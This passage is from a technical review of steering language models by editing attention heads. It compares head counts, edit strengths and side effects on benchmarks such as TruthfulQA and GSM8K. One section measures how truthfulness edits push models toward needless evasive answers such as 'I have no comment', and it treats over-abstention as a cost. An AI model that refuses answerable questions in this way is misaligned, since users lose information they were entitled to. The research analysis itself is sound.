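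Roughly tripling the head count helped CLUTRR in every model, MQuAKE only in Gemma-7B, and TruthfulQA in none of them.

### Why a trained offset needs no strength setting

LoFiT has no α because training already sets the length of each offset. If training has found the offsets that minimise the loss L (the error on the training examples), then multiplying all of them by a strength α cannot reduce the loss any further:

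$$\left.\frac{d}{d\alpha} L(\alpha v)\right|_{\alpha = 1} = 0$$

The best strength along the trained direction is therefore already 1.

Real training only approximates this minimum. On these tasks Yin and colleagues stopped after five passes through the data, so the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, limits how large the offsets can grow. They found that training with fewer heads needed a larger learning rate. On TruthfulQA with Llama 2-7B they used 0.01 at 3% of heads and 0.005 at 10%. The learning rate thus partly controls the strength of the edit, as α does in ITI, and they retuned it when they changed the head count. The loss covers only the training task, so nothing in it prevents side effects, and LoFiT's written answers were somewhat less informative than those of the unedited model.

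The same reasoning explains why the trained curve can flatten where the fixed one falls. If LoFiT keeps its K heads and adds one more, training can leave the new head's offset at zero and recover the old solution, so the lowest reachable training loss never rises with the head count. ITI moves the new head by α standard deviations whether or not that helps. LoFiT's accuracy on new questions could still fall if the model used the extra parameters to memorise its training examples, but the MQuAKE and CLUTRR curves show no sign of this.

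Extra heads eventually stop helping, probably because they add freedom the task doesn't need. In Llama 2-7B, each edited head contributes 128 adjustable numbers to its layer's constant vector of 4,096. Training can reach only a small part of the possible vectors with one head, but nearly any of them with all 32 heads in the layer. Once it can reach a good vector, adding more heads helps little.

RED, another training method in Yin and colleagues' comparison, edits every head by training a scaling factor and an offset for each number in the head's output. On Llama 2-7B, it scored 56.3 on TruthfulQA's MC1, 75.9 on MQuAKE and 89.1 on CLUTRR, while LoFiT with 10% of heads scored 56.3, 73.7 and 92.0. Because RED uses scaling as well as offsets, these results don't strictly show how LoFiT would perform with every head edited, but they do show that performance doesn't have to collapse when a trained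 edit is applied to every head.

Training the offsets also makes the choice of heads less important. Yin and colleagues trained offsets for a random 3% of each model's heads and reached an average accuracy of 69.4% across the three models and three tasks. The unedited models averaged about 38.5%, and the heads LoFiT selects reached 73.4%, so random heads gave nearly nine tenths of the gain.

### Eight heads for mathematics

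In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) used fixed offsets to improve answers to math problems and found that editing very few heads was enough. Their prompts told the model to answer without explanation. They ran each training problem once, marked the answer right or wrong, and recorded every head's output at the last token of the prompt. They computed the offsets with ITI's formula, but used the average over correctly answered problems instead of the average over true answers.

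The head selection differs from ITI's. COMPASS scores a head by how far its offset pushes the model's first word towards words that tend to open a correct answer. Let p₊ and p₋ be the frequencies of each first token in correct and incorrect answers, and W the matrix that turns the final stream vector into a score for every token. The score of a head is then

$$s_l^h = \left\langle W^{\top}(p_+ - p_-),\; \sigma_l^h \, Q_l^h \, \theta_l^h \right\rangle$$

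The brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when the head's contribution to the stream is long and points towards the favourable tokens. Because later layers transform a contribution before it reaches the output, scores from layers far apart aren't comparable. COMPASS therefore picks its eight heads from a narrow band of layers near the end of the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best band tested was the last layer alone.

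Editing those eight heads, 0.8% of the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 65.0% to 83.7%. The researchers then removed the lower-ranked heads without changing α.

| Edited heads | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 |
| 1 | 75.1 |
| 2 | 80.4 |
| 4 | 81.9 |
| 8 | 83.7 |

By the paper's count, editing one head gave 10.0 of the 18.7 points gained by editing eight. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's main results give a different baseline for the unedited model, 66.8%. One head may be capable of more, since α was not raised to compensate for editing seven fewer heads. The score was still rising slightly at eight heads, the most tested, so the sweep doesn't show where a decline would begin.

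The number of heads is less surprising because the edit works through how the answer begins. Correct answers often started with "To", as in "To find the total", and the edit makes the model start that way and then work the problem out. On a question about milk from two groups of sheep, the unedited model answered 15 kg, while the edited model calculated 15 and 30 and gave the correct total of 45. Llama's accuracy with the edit was about the same as with an ordinary prompt for step-by-step reasoning (83.4%). Much of the gain therefore comes from reversing the instruction not to explain, which changing the opening words can do.

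Dutta and colleagues also edited eight random heads from the same band and tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Accuracy was 40.8% without edits, 41.1% with the random heads edited and 45.0% with the selected heads edited. Editing the selected heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gain of four points is weak support for the paper's conclusion that both the heads and the direction are necessary. A test on GSM8K, where the gain is much larger, would have been more informative. The paper has stronger evidence that the selected heads matter on GSM8K, because reversing the sign of their offsets lowered accuracy to 46.8%, well below the unedited model.

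### A third of the heads for shorter reasoning

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, arrived at a very different number of heads with an edit called CREST. It reduces how often reasoning models double back in the long chains of steps they write before answering. They labelled a step as non-linear if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", then trained a probe on each head to tell these steps from ordinary ones.

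In a preliminary experiment on the 7% of heads with the best probes, subtracting a multiple of each head's average output on non-linear steps changed the number of those steps, and the number varied with the size of the multiple. The same edit to the 7% of heads with the worst probes left the number almost unchanged.

The full method drops the strength setting. After each reasoning step it removes the part of the head's output that lies along the non-linear direction v and stretches the remainder back to the original length:

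$$\hat{z} = \lVert z \rVert \; \frac{z - (z \cdot v)\,v}{\lVert z - (z \cdot v)\,v \rVert}$$

Here v has length one. Zhang and colleagues tested different shares of heads on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and found the best results at about 38%. They used that share in their other experiments, although they describe the method as keeping only the top 10%.

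The accuracy evidence for this optimum comes from only 90 problems, taken from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination papers of 2022 to 2024. CREST raised the smaller model's accuracy from 17.8% to 20.0%, a difference of two problems, and left the larger model's at 44.4%. The reduction in length is more convincing, with 21% fewer tokens for the smaller model and 31% fewer for the larger one. Thus 38% of heads is mainly the share that shortens reasoning most without an evident loss of accuracy, which is a different goal from maximizing accuracy.

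### Why the best head count varies so much

| Method | Intended effect | How the edit is set | Best head count | Strength as the head count changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS | Worked-out answers in mathematics | Difference of averages | 8 (0.8%), the most tested | Fixed |
| REAL | True answers | Difference of averages | 30 (2.9%) | Apparently fixed |
| ITI | True answers | Difference of averages | 48 (4.7%) | Varied along with K |
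| LoFiT | Correct answers on each task | Training | Level from 10–20% | Set by training |
| CREST | Shorter reasoning | Removal of one component | About 38% | No strength to set |

The two methods that edit the highest shares of heads are the ones that limit the size of their edits. LoFiT can leave an offset near zero. CREST preserves the length of a head's output and turns it by at most a right angle, so the change is never more than about 1.4 times that length. It also acts only once per reasoning step. An ITI offset of 15 standard deviations has no comparable limit and is added at every token.

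Editing every head has both lowered and raised scores on TruthfulQA. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, adding fixed offsets to every head lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 score from 28.5 to 17.8. In Yin and colleagues' tests, RED's trained edit to every head raised the base Llama 2-7B's score from 28.4 to 56.3. The two models differ, and RED also learned from labelled examples how to answer this type of question, which explains its high score. Still, the number of heads edited can't be what lowered the score under the fixed edit.

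Retuning the strength for each number of heads also matters. Editing all heads with ITI at α = 5 scored 2.6 points above unedited LLaMA-7B on multiple choice, while editing all heads at a strength that was probably 15 scored 10.7 points below unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat. The models differ, and the units of strength may too, but both results fit the idea that testing different head counts at one fixed strength makes large counts look worse than they would with retuning. COMPASS is biased against small head counts instead, because it tuned α with eight heads and then tested fewer. Even with the best α for each, editing ITI's 48 chosen heads beat editing all heads by 6.9 points on True×Info.

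Better head selection mostly improves results at a given number of heads. REAL's heads beat ITI's by about six points at ten heads and by about four at 100, and the gap must disappear at 1,024, when every head is edited. The choice of heads can also determine whether an edit helps or hurts. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI's and REAL's top 48 heads barely overlap, ITI lowered MC1 from 40.2 to 24.5 and REAL raised it to 44.4. Probe-ranked heads also did badly in Dutta and colleagues' tests, where ITI lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6%. The choice matters less with trained offsets. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, REAL's ranking improved ITI by 4.2 points but improved LoFiT, which trains its offsets, by only 1.3. CREST and ITI both rank heads by probe accuracy, yet CREST's best share of heads was about eight times ITI's. The ranking method alone therefore probably doesn't explain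 a high best share, although a poor ranking could require editing more heads to include the useful ones.

The task has a smaller but visible effect. When LoFiT edited 10% of heads instead of 3%, it did no better on TruthfulQA but improved on CLUTRR in all three models. The useful heads also differ between tasks. LoFiT's selections for any two tasks shared less than a third of their heads, and training TruthfulQA offsets on heads chosen for another task lowered the score by up to ten points. On Llama 2-13B, those heads could do worse than random ones. The choice of heads mattered much less on CLUTRR, where random heads scored slightly higher on the same model than the heads LoFiT selected, 90.7% against 89.7%.

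## Can fewer heads with larger offsets replace more heads with smaller ones?

Fewer heads with larger offsets can partly replace more heads with smaller ones, because adding heads and increasing the offsets both push a model further from its usual behaviour. But when the total size of the edit stays roughly constant, a few well-chosen heads with large offsets usually change the target behaviour more than many heads with small offsets, and often harm fluency more.

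### Two edits of the same total length

Suppose every chosen head has a spread of σ = 1 and a direction of length one, so that each offset has length α. Offsets for different heads change different numbers in the model, so they are perpendicular to each other and their lengths combine as in Pythagoras' theorem:

$$D = \alpha \sqrt{K}$$

The total length is about 104 both for 48 heads at α = 15 and for 12 heads at α = 30. By this measure, an edit with a quarter as many heads needs twice the strength to match.

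In the residual stream, however, these offsets can reinforce or cancel each other. If mapping them into the stream leaves their lengths unchanged, and c is the average cosine between pairs of offsets (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions, negative for opposing ones), the length of their sum is

$$L = \alpha \sqrt{K + K(K-1)\,c}$$

| Average cosine c | 48 heads at α = 15 | 12 heads at α = 30 | α at which 12 heads match the 48 |
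|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 25 | 92 | 8 |
| 0 | 104 | 104 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 248 | 151 | 49 |
| 1 | 720 | 360 | 60 |

The strength 12 heads need to match 48 ranges from 8 to 60, depending on how the offsets line up. Even a slight tendency for offsets to cancel matters, because 48 heads form 1,128 pairs and 12 heads form only 66.

The formula is exact only for heads in the same layer, because later layers can amplify or weaken what earlier ones add. The top 12 heads may also be in fewer layers than the top 48, and the heads ranked 13th to 48th are usually less useful than the top 12.

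### Comparisons at roughly equal length

The results for ITI on LLaMA-7B show that total length doesn't determine the effect. If σ is the same for every head, *Inference-Time Intervention*'s edit to all 1,024 heads at α = 5 has a total length of 160, and its edit to 48 heads at α = 20 has a total length of 139. Yet the longer edit raised True×Info by less than half as much and caused less than a third as much KL divergence.

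The sweeps by Zhan and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat allow a similar comparison. One sweep varied the strength with 48 heads, and the other varied the head count at a strength that was probably 15. Pairing the settings with nearly equal values of α√K gives these MC1 scores for the unweighted version of REAL:

| α√K, approximately | Fewer heads, larger offsets | MC1 (%) | More heads, smaller offsets | MC1 (%) |
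|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 5 heads at 15 | 37.13 | 48 heads at 5 | 34.17 |
| 68 | 20 heads at 15 | 39.82 | 48 heads at 10 | 35.27 |
| 136 | 48 heads at 20 | 38.14 | 80 heads at 15 | 31.09 |
| 210 | 48 heads at 30 | 33.09 | 200 heads at 15 | 27.35 |

The edit with fewer heads scored higher in all four pairs, by three to seven points. Fewer heads also do better when the settings are matched by K × α, which assumes that all offsets point the same way. The first gap could be noise, but a seven-point gap is less likely to be. The lengths match only approximately, because REAL's offsets aren't scaled by σ. Fewer heads probably do better here because the ranking puts the most useful heads first.

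*LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of matching into its method. It starts from a list of words tied to the behaviour, such as insults for toxicity. It finds the heads whose output is easiest to reconstruct from the directions that make the model produce those words, and restricts each head's offset to those directions. The paper also tests a version that edits every head. It scales each version's multiplier so that the lengths of all its offsets, measured in the residual stream, sum to the same total as in a standard whole-layer edit. It then tunes a second factor, the overall strength, separately for each version.

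In two of the nine combinations of model and task, tuning gave both versions the same overall strength, so their total lengths match. The sycophancy score, from 0 to 100, measures how much a model flatters the user. The other task was to steer film review continuations from positive to negative. Lower values are better for both targets and for perplexity.

| Task and model | Edited heads | Multiplier | Target | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
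|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | None | – | 66.5 | 62.0 | 7.2 |
| | 42 | 105 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 8.7 |
| | 1,024 | 7.66 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 7.4 |
| Positive reviews, Llama-8B | None | – | 67.5% | 64.9 | 8.5 |
| | 44 | 50.5 | 11.9% | 64.9 | 13.6 |
| | 1,024 | 2.72 | 36.9% | 64.8 | 8.7 |

Concentrating the same total offset length in about 4% of the heads nearly doubled the effect on sycophancy and moved the reviews much further. It also raised perplexity more, so in these cases editing fewer heads acted like a larger dose.

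The pattern was similar when each version used its own best strength, which the researchers defined as the strength with the lowest target score that kept perplexity below twice its original value and MMLU above 99% of its original score. The edit with fewer heads had the better target score in eight of the nine combinations and the higher perplexity in eight. It was better on every measure only for toxicity on Mistral-7B, where, with a third of the total length, it reduced toxic answers to 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for the all-heads edit, and had slightly lower perplexity (8.2 against 8.5).

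### Grids that vary both settings

Testing many combinations of K and α shows more directly whether one can replace the other, but papers often report only the best combination. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), for example, searches 30 combinations, with K from 1 to 50 and α from 1 to 15, and lists the best pair for each model. K in that study is the number of heads used to build the steering vector. A single best pair doesn't show whether nearby combinations were almost as good.

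*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA across a grid of head counts (K) and strengths (α). Its method, FASB, adds offsets only when probes indicate that an answer is going wrong, and their strength depends on how wrong the answer appears to be. MC1, MC2 and True kept rising as K and α increased, while Info fell. True×Info was highest with 18 heads and a strength of 60, and MC2 was highest at a different combination.

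MC1 had no inverted U in this grid, unlike in the tests of ITI. Cheng and colleagues attributed FASB's tolerance of high strengths to the fact that it leaves some answers unedited and adjusts the strength for the rest. FASB's 60 isn't four times as strong as ITI's 15, because 60 is an upper limit and multiplies the probe's weights, with no σ in the formula.

If raising α could make up for lowering K, many combinations of the two would tie for the best True×Info. Reporting a single best combination doesn't rule that out, since several others could be within sampling error of it. The scores that Cheng and colleagues discuss also don't include KL divergence or perplexity, so they can't be used to tell which of two equally good combinations does less damage to ordinary text.

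The grid in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is stronger evidence against a single dose, though it involves a different kind of edit. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 672 heads, answered questions using 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers ranked heads by their attention to that document while the model answered. They then changed where the top heads attended, whereas ITI changes a head's output.

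A head decides where to look by comparing a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier token. The higher the score for a pair, the more weight the earlier token gets. The researchers trained one direction for queries and one for keys to maximise attention to the right document, then added α times each direction. With edited query q + αa and edited key k + αb, the score for earlier token *j* becomes

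$$(q + \alpha a)\cdot(k_j + \alpha b) = q\cdot k_j + \alpha\, a\cdot k_j + \left(\alpha\, q\cdot b + \alpha^2\, a\cdot b\right)$$

The part in brackets is the same for every token, so the softmax that turns scores into weights cancels it. *DISCO* (2025) proves that adding a constant vector to all keys leaves a head's attention unchanged. If Zhu and colleagues' edit adds the same vector to every key just before the model computes the scores, only the edit's query direction has any effect.

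Here, α exponentially changes the ratio between two tokens' attention weights, but the weights still add up to one. The head can therefore only redistribute its attention among existing tokens, whereas the strength of an ITI offset sets how far the head's output moves, without this limit.

The best result was 67.1% accuracy with 20 heads at α = 0.3, compared with 59.4% for the unedited model. Accuracy was nearly the same at α = 0.4 (67.0%), then fell to 65.1% at 0.5 and 45.8% at 1.0. The strongest edits also increased attention to the wrong documents.

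With positive strengths, editing more than 20 heads always gave lower accuracy than editing 20. If K and α were interchangeable, editing more heads should have helped when α was low, because the total edit would still have been small. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the directions help only on heads that already attend to the relevant document.

Accuracy also peaked at 20 heads in their other grid. There, they told the model which document was relevant and raised a head's attention to it from π to π^τ, with τ below 1. A head that gave the document 20% of its attention would give it 38% at τ = 0.6 and 85% at τ = 0.1. At all three values of τ below 1, accuracy rose as they edited up to 20 heads, then declined. The highest accuracy was 91.6%, with 20 heads at τ = 0.1. Editing 600 heads at τ = 0.1 lowered accuracy below the unedited model's 59%.

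The choice of heads also changes the effective strength of an edit when K and α stay fixed. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compares two ways of choosing heads for edits to queries. One picks the heads that best separate examples with and without the target concept, and the other picks the heads where the edit is most likely to redirect attention harmfully. Editing the second group steered the model more strongly but also reduced its general usefulness more.

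### Gain compared at the same KL divergence

We can compare the side effects of different combinations of K and α by their KL divergence. In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) ran ITI and their own variant, NL-ITI, on Llama 2-7B with many combinations of K and α, and plotted each one's MC1 score against its KL divergence. NL-ITI ranks heads with small neural networks instead of linear probes. It also averages activations over several tokens at the end of each answer, while ITI uses only the last token.

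NL-ITI scored higher than ITI at every KL divergence tested, and its MC1 score on TruthfulQA peaked near a KL of 0.5. Hoscilowicz and colleagues used the plot to compare the two methods and did not discuss which combination of head count and strength worked best at a given KL.

ITI raised MC1 from 33.5% to 36.4% with a KL divergence of 0.40. In one ablation, NL-ITI with linear probes, which still averages over tokens, reached 43.0% with a KL of 0.25. That improvement came from better information about heads and directions, not from using fewer heads with larger offsets.

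None of these studies gives numbers for two combinations of head count and α from the same method that reach the same gain at different KL divergences. The ITI results allow a rough estimate. For small edits, gain should grow roughly in proportion to α, and KL divergence in proportion to its square. On that basis, the 48-head edit would need an α of about 8 to match the 4.9-point gain from editing all heads, and its KL divergence would be about 0.05 instead of 0.08. That would favour fewer heads, but α = 20 is far from small, so the estimate could easily be wrong.

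### Editing fewer tokens instead of fewer heads

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, studied a similar trade-off. They added one vector to the residual stream at a single layer, but only at a random share p of the tokens. The vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features that are often easy to interpret. They tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B to write less toxic text and to express fear or sadness.

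They first chose the best α for editing every token, then kept it fixed while changing p. For Gemma-2 2B, the results were:

| Share of tokens edited (p) | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Reducing p from 0.9 to 0.5 removed about a tenth of the effect on toxicity but more than half of the effect on fear. The toxicity effect had already started to level off, so editing fewer tokens reduced it only slightly. Sparse editing without a higher strength therefore works best when the full edit is stronger than necessary.

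When the researchers retuned α for fear at each p, subject to a limit on the loss of fluency, the best strength tended to rise as p fell. In their toxicity test on Gemma, perplexity and repetition increased with p. They took those measurements at a fixed α, so the sparser edits also had less effect. The results therefore don't show that a sparse, strong edit reduces fluency less than a dense, weak one with the same effect.

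Eshraghi and colleagues found that raising either p or α moved the stream further from its original values, and they described the two as substitutable ways to get the same behaviour. By analogy, this supports retuning α whenever the number of edited heads changes. ITI's results fit this, since its best strength was 5 when editing all heads and 20 when editing 48.

We can't use the analogy to calculate how much α must increase to make up for a smaller K. Each chosen token receives the same vector, while each head has its own direction and some heads are much more useful than others. Also, if a token is left unedited, no offset acts directly on the prediction made there, whereas editing even one head usually affects every token.

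The researchers also protected fluency by rescaling the edited stream to its original length, limiting how far it could move along the chosen direction, and penalising repeated words. ITI has none of these safeguards, so editing fewer heads may raise its best strength less than the token results suggest.

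## Does a stronger edit make answers less informative?

A stronger edit usually makes answers less informative. Researchers have scored six models' answers on TruthfulQA with and without ITI. In all six, the share of true answers was higher with ITI and the share of informative answers was lower, by about 2 points in one model and 19 in another.

### How a push towards truth becomes a push towards silence

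TruthfulQA counts evasive answers such as "I have no comment" as truthful. Answers can be roughly divided into useful (true and informative), false, and evasive. The goal of an edit is to turn false answers into useful ones, but turning them into evasive ones raises the True score by the same amount. Turning useful answers into evasive ones doesn't change the True score.

The standard test setup makes evasion easy. The prompt before every question, printed in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain, and gives that reply to a sample question about the square root of a banana. The phrase is therefore already a likely output, and a small push towards caution can be enough to produce it. The reference answers probably add to this, since Yin and colleagues note that "I have no comment" is one of them for many TruthfulQA questions.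 If ITI's average over true answers includes such replies, its direction points partly towards them.

A constant offset also favours evasion because it is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one but can encourage an evasive reply that fits them all.

Li and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B by raising α and plotting the model's truthfulness alongside the number of questions it answered with "I have no comment". They found that the gain in truthfulness came with a loss of helpfulness. Counting only that phrase understates the effect, though. When asked for the world's favourite airline, the unedited model named Singapore Airlines, but the edited model replied that the answer "is not known", which would not be counted.

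The edit sometimes made answers more informative. When asked what rainbows taste like, the unedited model had no comment, while the edited model answered that rainbows do not have a taste.

### The informativeness scores in ITI's own tests

The main results in *Inference-Time Intervention* give True and True×Info but leave out Info. Dividing the product by True recovers it.

| Model | True (%) | True×Info (%) | Implied Info (%) |
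|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 30.5 | 96.5 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 49.1 | 43.5 | 88.6 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 99.4 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 66.6 | 65.1 | 97.7 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 92.6 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 88.6 | 74.0 | 83.5 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. The division seems accurate enough, because the paper's appendix directly reports Info scores of 96.7% for the unedited model and 93.3% for the edited one in one run on LLaMA-7B. The edited score is higher than 88.6% because the two runs used different amounts of data to find the directions.

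ITI doubled Alpaca's True score with almost no loss of informativeness, so making answers more truthful doesn't always make them less informative. Vicuna's True score rose by about as many points, but its Info score fell by nine. Vicuna gave more evasive answers than Alpaca before the edit, and ITI also changed its predictions on ordinary text more than twice as much as Alpaca's, measured by KL divergence. Either difference could explain why Vicuna lost more informativeness, but two models are too few to tell.

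### Later measurements

Yin and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both used ITI as a baseline for their own methods and reported Info separately.

| Model | Method | True (%) | Info (%) | True×Info (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | None | 35.7 | 92.7 | 33.1 |
| | ITI | 52.3 | 81.4 | 42.6 |
| | LoFiT | 67.2 | 87.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 2-13B | None | 38.6 | 93.9 | 36.3 |
| | ITI | 46.9 | 78.5 | 36.8 |
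| | LoFiT | 67.5 | 90.7 | 61.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 66.83 | 99.51 | 66.50 |
| | ITI | 94.49 | 80.55 | 76.11 |

The first six rows come from Yin and colleagues, and the last two from Cheng and colleagues. ITI lowered Info by 11 to 19 points in these models, far more than sampling error on about 800 questions would explain.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI brought True to about 94%, the score Lin and colleagues measured for humans. But nearly a fifth of the edited model's answers were uninformative, compared with one in 200 before the edit.

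LoFiT's trained offsets scored higher than ITI's on both True and Info, but they still lowered Info by 5 points on Llama 2-7B and 3 points on Llama 2-13B. RED, which trains an edit to every head, raised Llama 2-13B's True score to 67.0% and its Info score from 93.9% to 94.6%. Training on labelled answers can therefore make a model much more truthful without making it less informative.

### What the product hides

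Under ITI, the share of false answers from Llama 2-13B fell by 8 points, but the share of uninformative ones rose by 15. These changes nearly offset each other in True×Info, which rose only from 36.3 to 36.8.

If every uninformative answer is true, as evasive answers nearly always are, the share of useful answers follows from the two scores:

$$\text{useful} = \text{True} + \text{Info} - 100$$

If some uninformative answers are also false, the real share is higher, so the formula gives a lower bound. For the best model that Lin and colleagues tested, it gives 21%, exactly the share they reported. Applied to ITI, it gives these estimates:

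| Model | Useful (%) | False (%) | Evasive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 28.1 → 37.7 | 68.4 → 50.9 | 3.5 → 11.4 |
| Alpaca | 32.1 → 64.3 | 67.3 → 33.4 | 0.6 → 2.3 |
| Vicuna | 48.2 → 72.1 | 44.4 → 11.4 | 7.4 → 16.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 → 33.7 | 64.3 → 47.7 | 7.3 → 18.6 |
| Llama 2-13B | 32.5 → 25.4 | 61.4 → 53.1 | 6.1 → 21.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 66.3 → 75.0 | 33.2 → 5.5 | 0.5 → 19.5 |

By this estimate, ITI made Llama 2-13B give fewer useful answers, although its True×Info rose slightly. Even if every false answer that disappeared had become evasive, about 7% of all answers must still have gone from useful to evasive. The conclusion that useful answers declined would be wrong only if at least a third of the edited model's uninformative answers were also false. For Llama 2-7B, True×Info rose by 9.5 points and the estimated share of useful answers rose by 5.3 points.

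The same arithmetic changes how another result in *Inference-Time Intervention* looks. Few-shot prompting, which puts sample questions and good answers before the real question, brought LLaMA-7B to 49.5% on True and a product of 49.5, so essentially all its answers were informative. Adding ITI raised True to 53.5% and the product to 51.4. But the implied Info fell to 96.1%, so the estimated share of useful answers stayed at about 49.5%, which suggests that nearly all the extra true answers were evasive.

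### How far to trust the automatic judges

These estimates depend on automatic judges, which make mistakes. Li and colleagues checked their judges by labelling answers from the original and edited LLaMA-7B themselves, without knowing which model had produced each one. They found that the judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but saw no sign that the judges favoured either model. They gave no figures for the size of the errors.

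The judge made some clear mistakes on the answers printed in the paper's appendix. It accepted an answer that called Auckland the capital of New Zealand, and one that said organ donation is dangerous because the donor may die. It also credited ITI with correcting an answer about Salieri and Mozart, although the new answer wrongly denied that the two composers were contemporaries. A commenter on the post *Inference-Time Intervention* guessed, after skimming these answers, that the judge gets perhaps 10–20% of them wrong.

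Errors of that size matter less if they are random. When a judge mislabels a share *e* of answers regardless of their content, a real gain of *g* points shows up as

$$g_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 2e)\, g$$

If the judge mislabeled 15% of answers at random, a 20-point gain would look like 14 points. Random errors hide part of an improvement but can't create one. A judge that tends to accept cautious or encyclopedic wording is a bigger problem, because the edit encourages that wording. The check by Li and colleagues is the only direct evidence against such a bias, and it covers one model.

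The judge has also changed from paper to paper. Yin and colleagues used GPT-4, and their prompt for judging truth included the reference answers and some incorrect ones. Their prompt for informativeness included scored examples, and they counted any answer rated 0.5 or higher as informative. In those examples, the score for abstaining depends on whether the question can be answered. "I have no comment" scores 1.0 when the question is who won the 2032 presidential election and 0.1 when it is what happens if you smash a mirror. One sentence in the prompt mistakenly describes a question as unanswerable when the judge knows the answer, but the examples make the intended rule clear. Even though this evaluation gives credit for some reasonable abstentions, ITI's Info scores still fell by 11 and 15 points.

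Cheng and colleagues judged answers with two fine-tuned Llama 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. The unedited Llama 2-7B chat model scored 66.8% on True in their test, while the unedited base model scored 35.7% in Yin and colleagues' test. The gap could come from the model, the judge or both. Comparisons between an edited and an unedited model within one paper avoid this problem.

### When abstaining is the better answer

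Some of the less informative answers are better. When asked which dessert all humans agree is the healthiest and most delicious, unedited LLaMA-7B answered chocolate, while the edited model declined to comment. No such agreement exists, so declining is better than answering chocolate, but explaining that people disagree would be better than either.

Whether a model should abstain depends on how much a false answer costs. Suppose a useful answer is worth 1, an evasive one 0, and a false one −c. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if

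$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a false answer does as much harm as a useful one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%. The same weighting can be applied to a whole edit. On the estimates above, ITI reduced Llama 2-13B's useful answers by 7.1 points and its false ones by 8.3 points, so it was worth using if c was above about 0.86. For the other five models, ITI increased useful answers and reduced false ones, so it was an improvement at any positive c.

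Models also need to abstain on the right questions, and applying the same edit to every question is a poor way to achieve that. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) tested a direction that separates questions a given text can answer from questions it can't. The researchers added the direction to a whole layer at one token position. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones. At the highest strength in the opposite direction, they abstained on 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. The direction controlled abstention very well, but at high strength it removed nearly all of the difference between the two kinds of question.

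TruthfulQA's Info score mostly doesn't distinguish sensible refusals from needless ones. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate rates for abstention and over-abstention (abstaining when the model should answer) for steering on Qwen3-4B. No published test of ITI on TruthfulQA reports the two rates separately, so nobody knows how many of its extra evasive answers were justified.

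Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, try to avoid the problem by using several directions per head instead of one. They group each head's true and false activations into clusters, pair the clusters, and edit each input along the direction that best matches its current activation. This raised True×Info by 9.9% on average over the best fixed-direction method, and they report that it avoids the collapse into refusals. Because True×Info is a product, the average gain doesn't show how much came from fewer refusals.

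### Does the edit change what a model knows or only how it talks?

The commenter who doubted the judge also argued that much of ITI's gain comes from style. On this view, the edit makes the model play a humble, careful character who sticks to facts and hesitates to make unsupported claims. TruthfulQA rewards that character because its questions are designed to draw out false answers. If so, the gain on this benchmark would be real, but it wouldn't prove that the model has a clean internal representation of truth, a claim Li and colleagues did not make.

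Some of the answers strongly support the objection. TruthfulQA has three categories of "confusion" questions, which describe a lesser-known person, place or thing that shares part of its name with a famous one. In these categories, the judge rated 13 of 46 answers false before ITI and true after it, but none of the 13 edited answers gave the name the question asked for. When the right answer was Jennifer Love Hewitt, the unedited model answered "Jennifer Lopez" and the edited one just "Jennifer". Other edited answers gave accurate biographical facts about the wrong person.

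Yin and colleagues found a similar hint in LoFiT. They looked at which words some of its trained offsets make more likely. For those trained on TruthfulQA, the words included "actual", "except", "rarely" and "particularly", which people use to qualify a claim. Few-shot prompting also matched ITI's True score on LLaMA-7B, as the commenter would expect if the edit mostly sets a tone.

On the questions about superstitions, however, ITI turned 8 of 22 answers from false to true, and none of the eight was a refusal. For example, the unedited model warned of bad luck for walking under a ladder, and the edited one answered that nothing happens. LLaMA-7B almost certainly had this information already, since a constant offset can't supply the answer to a new question. A change of style may let the model use the information, so the two explanations partly overlap.

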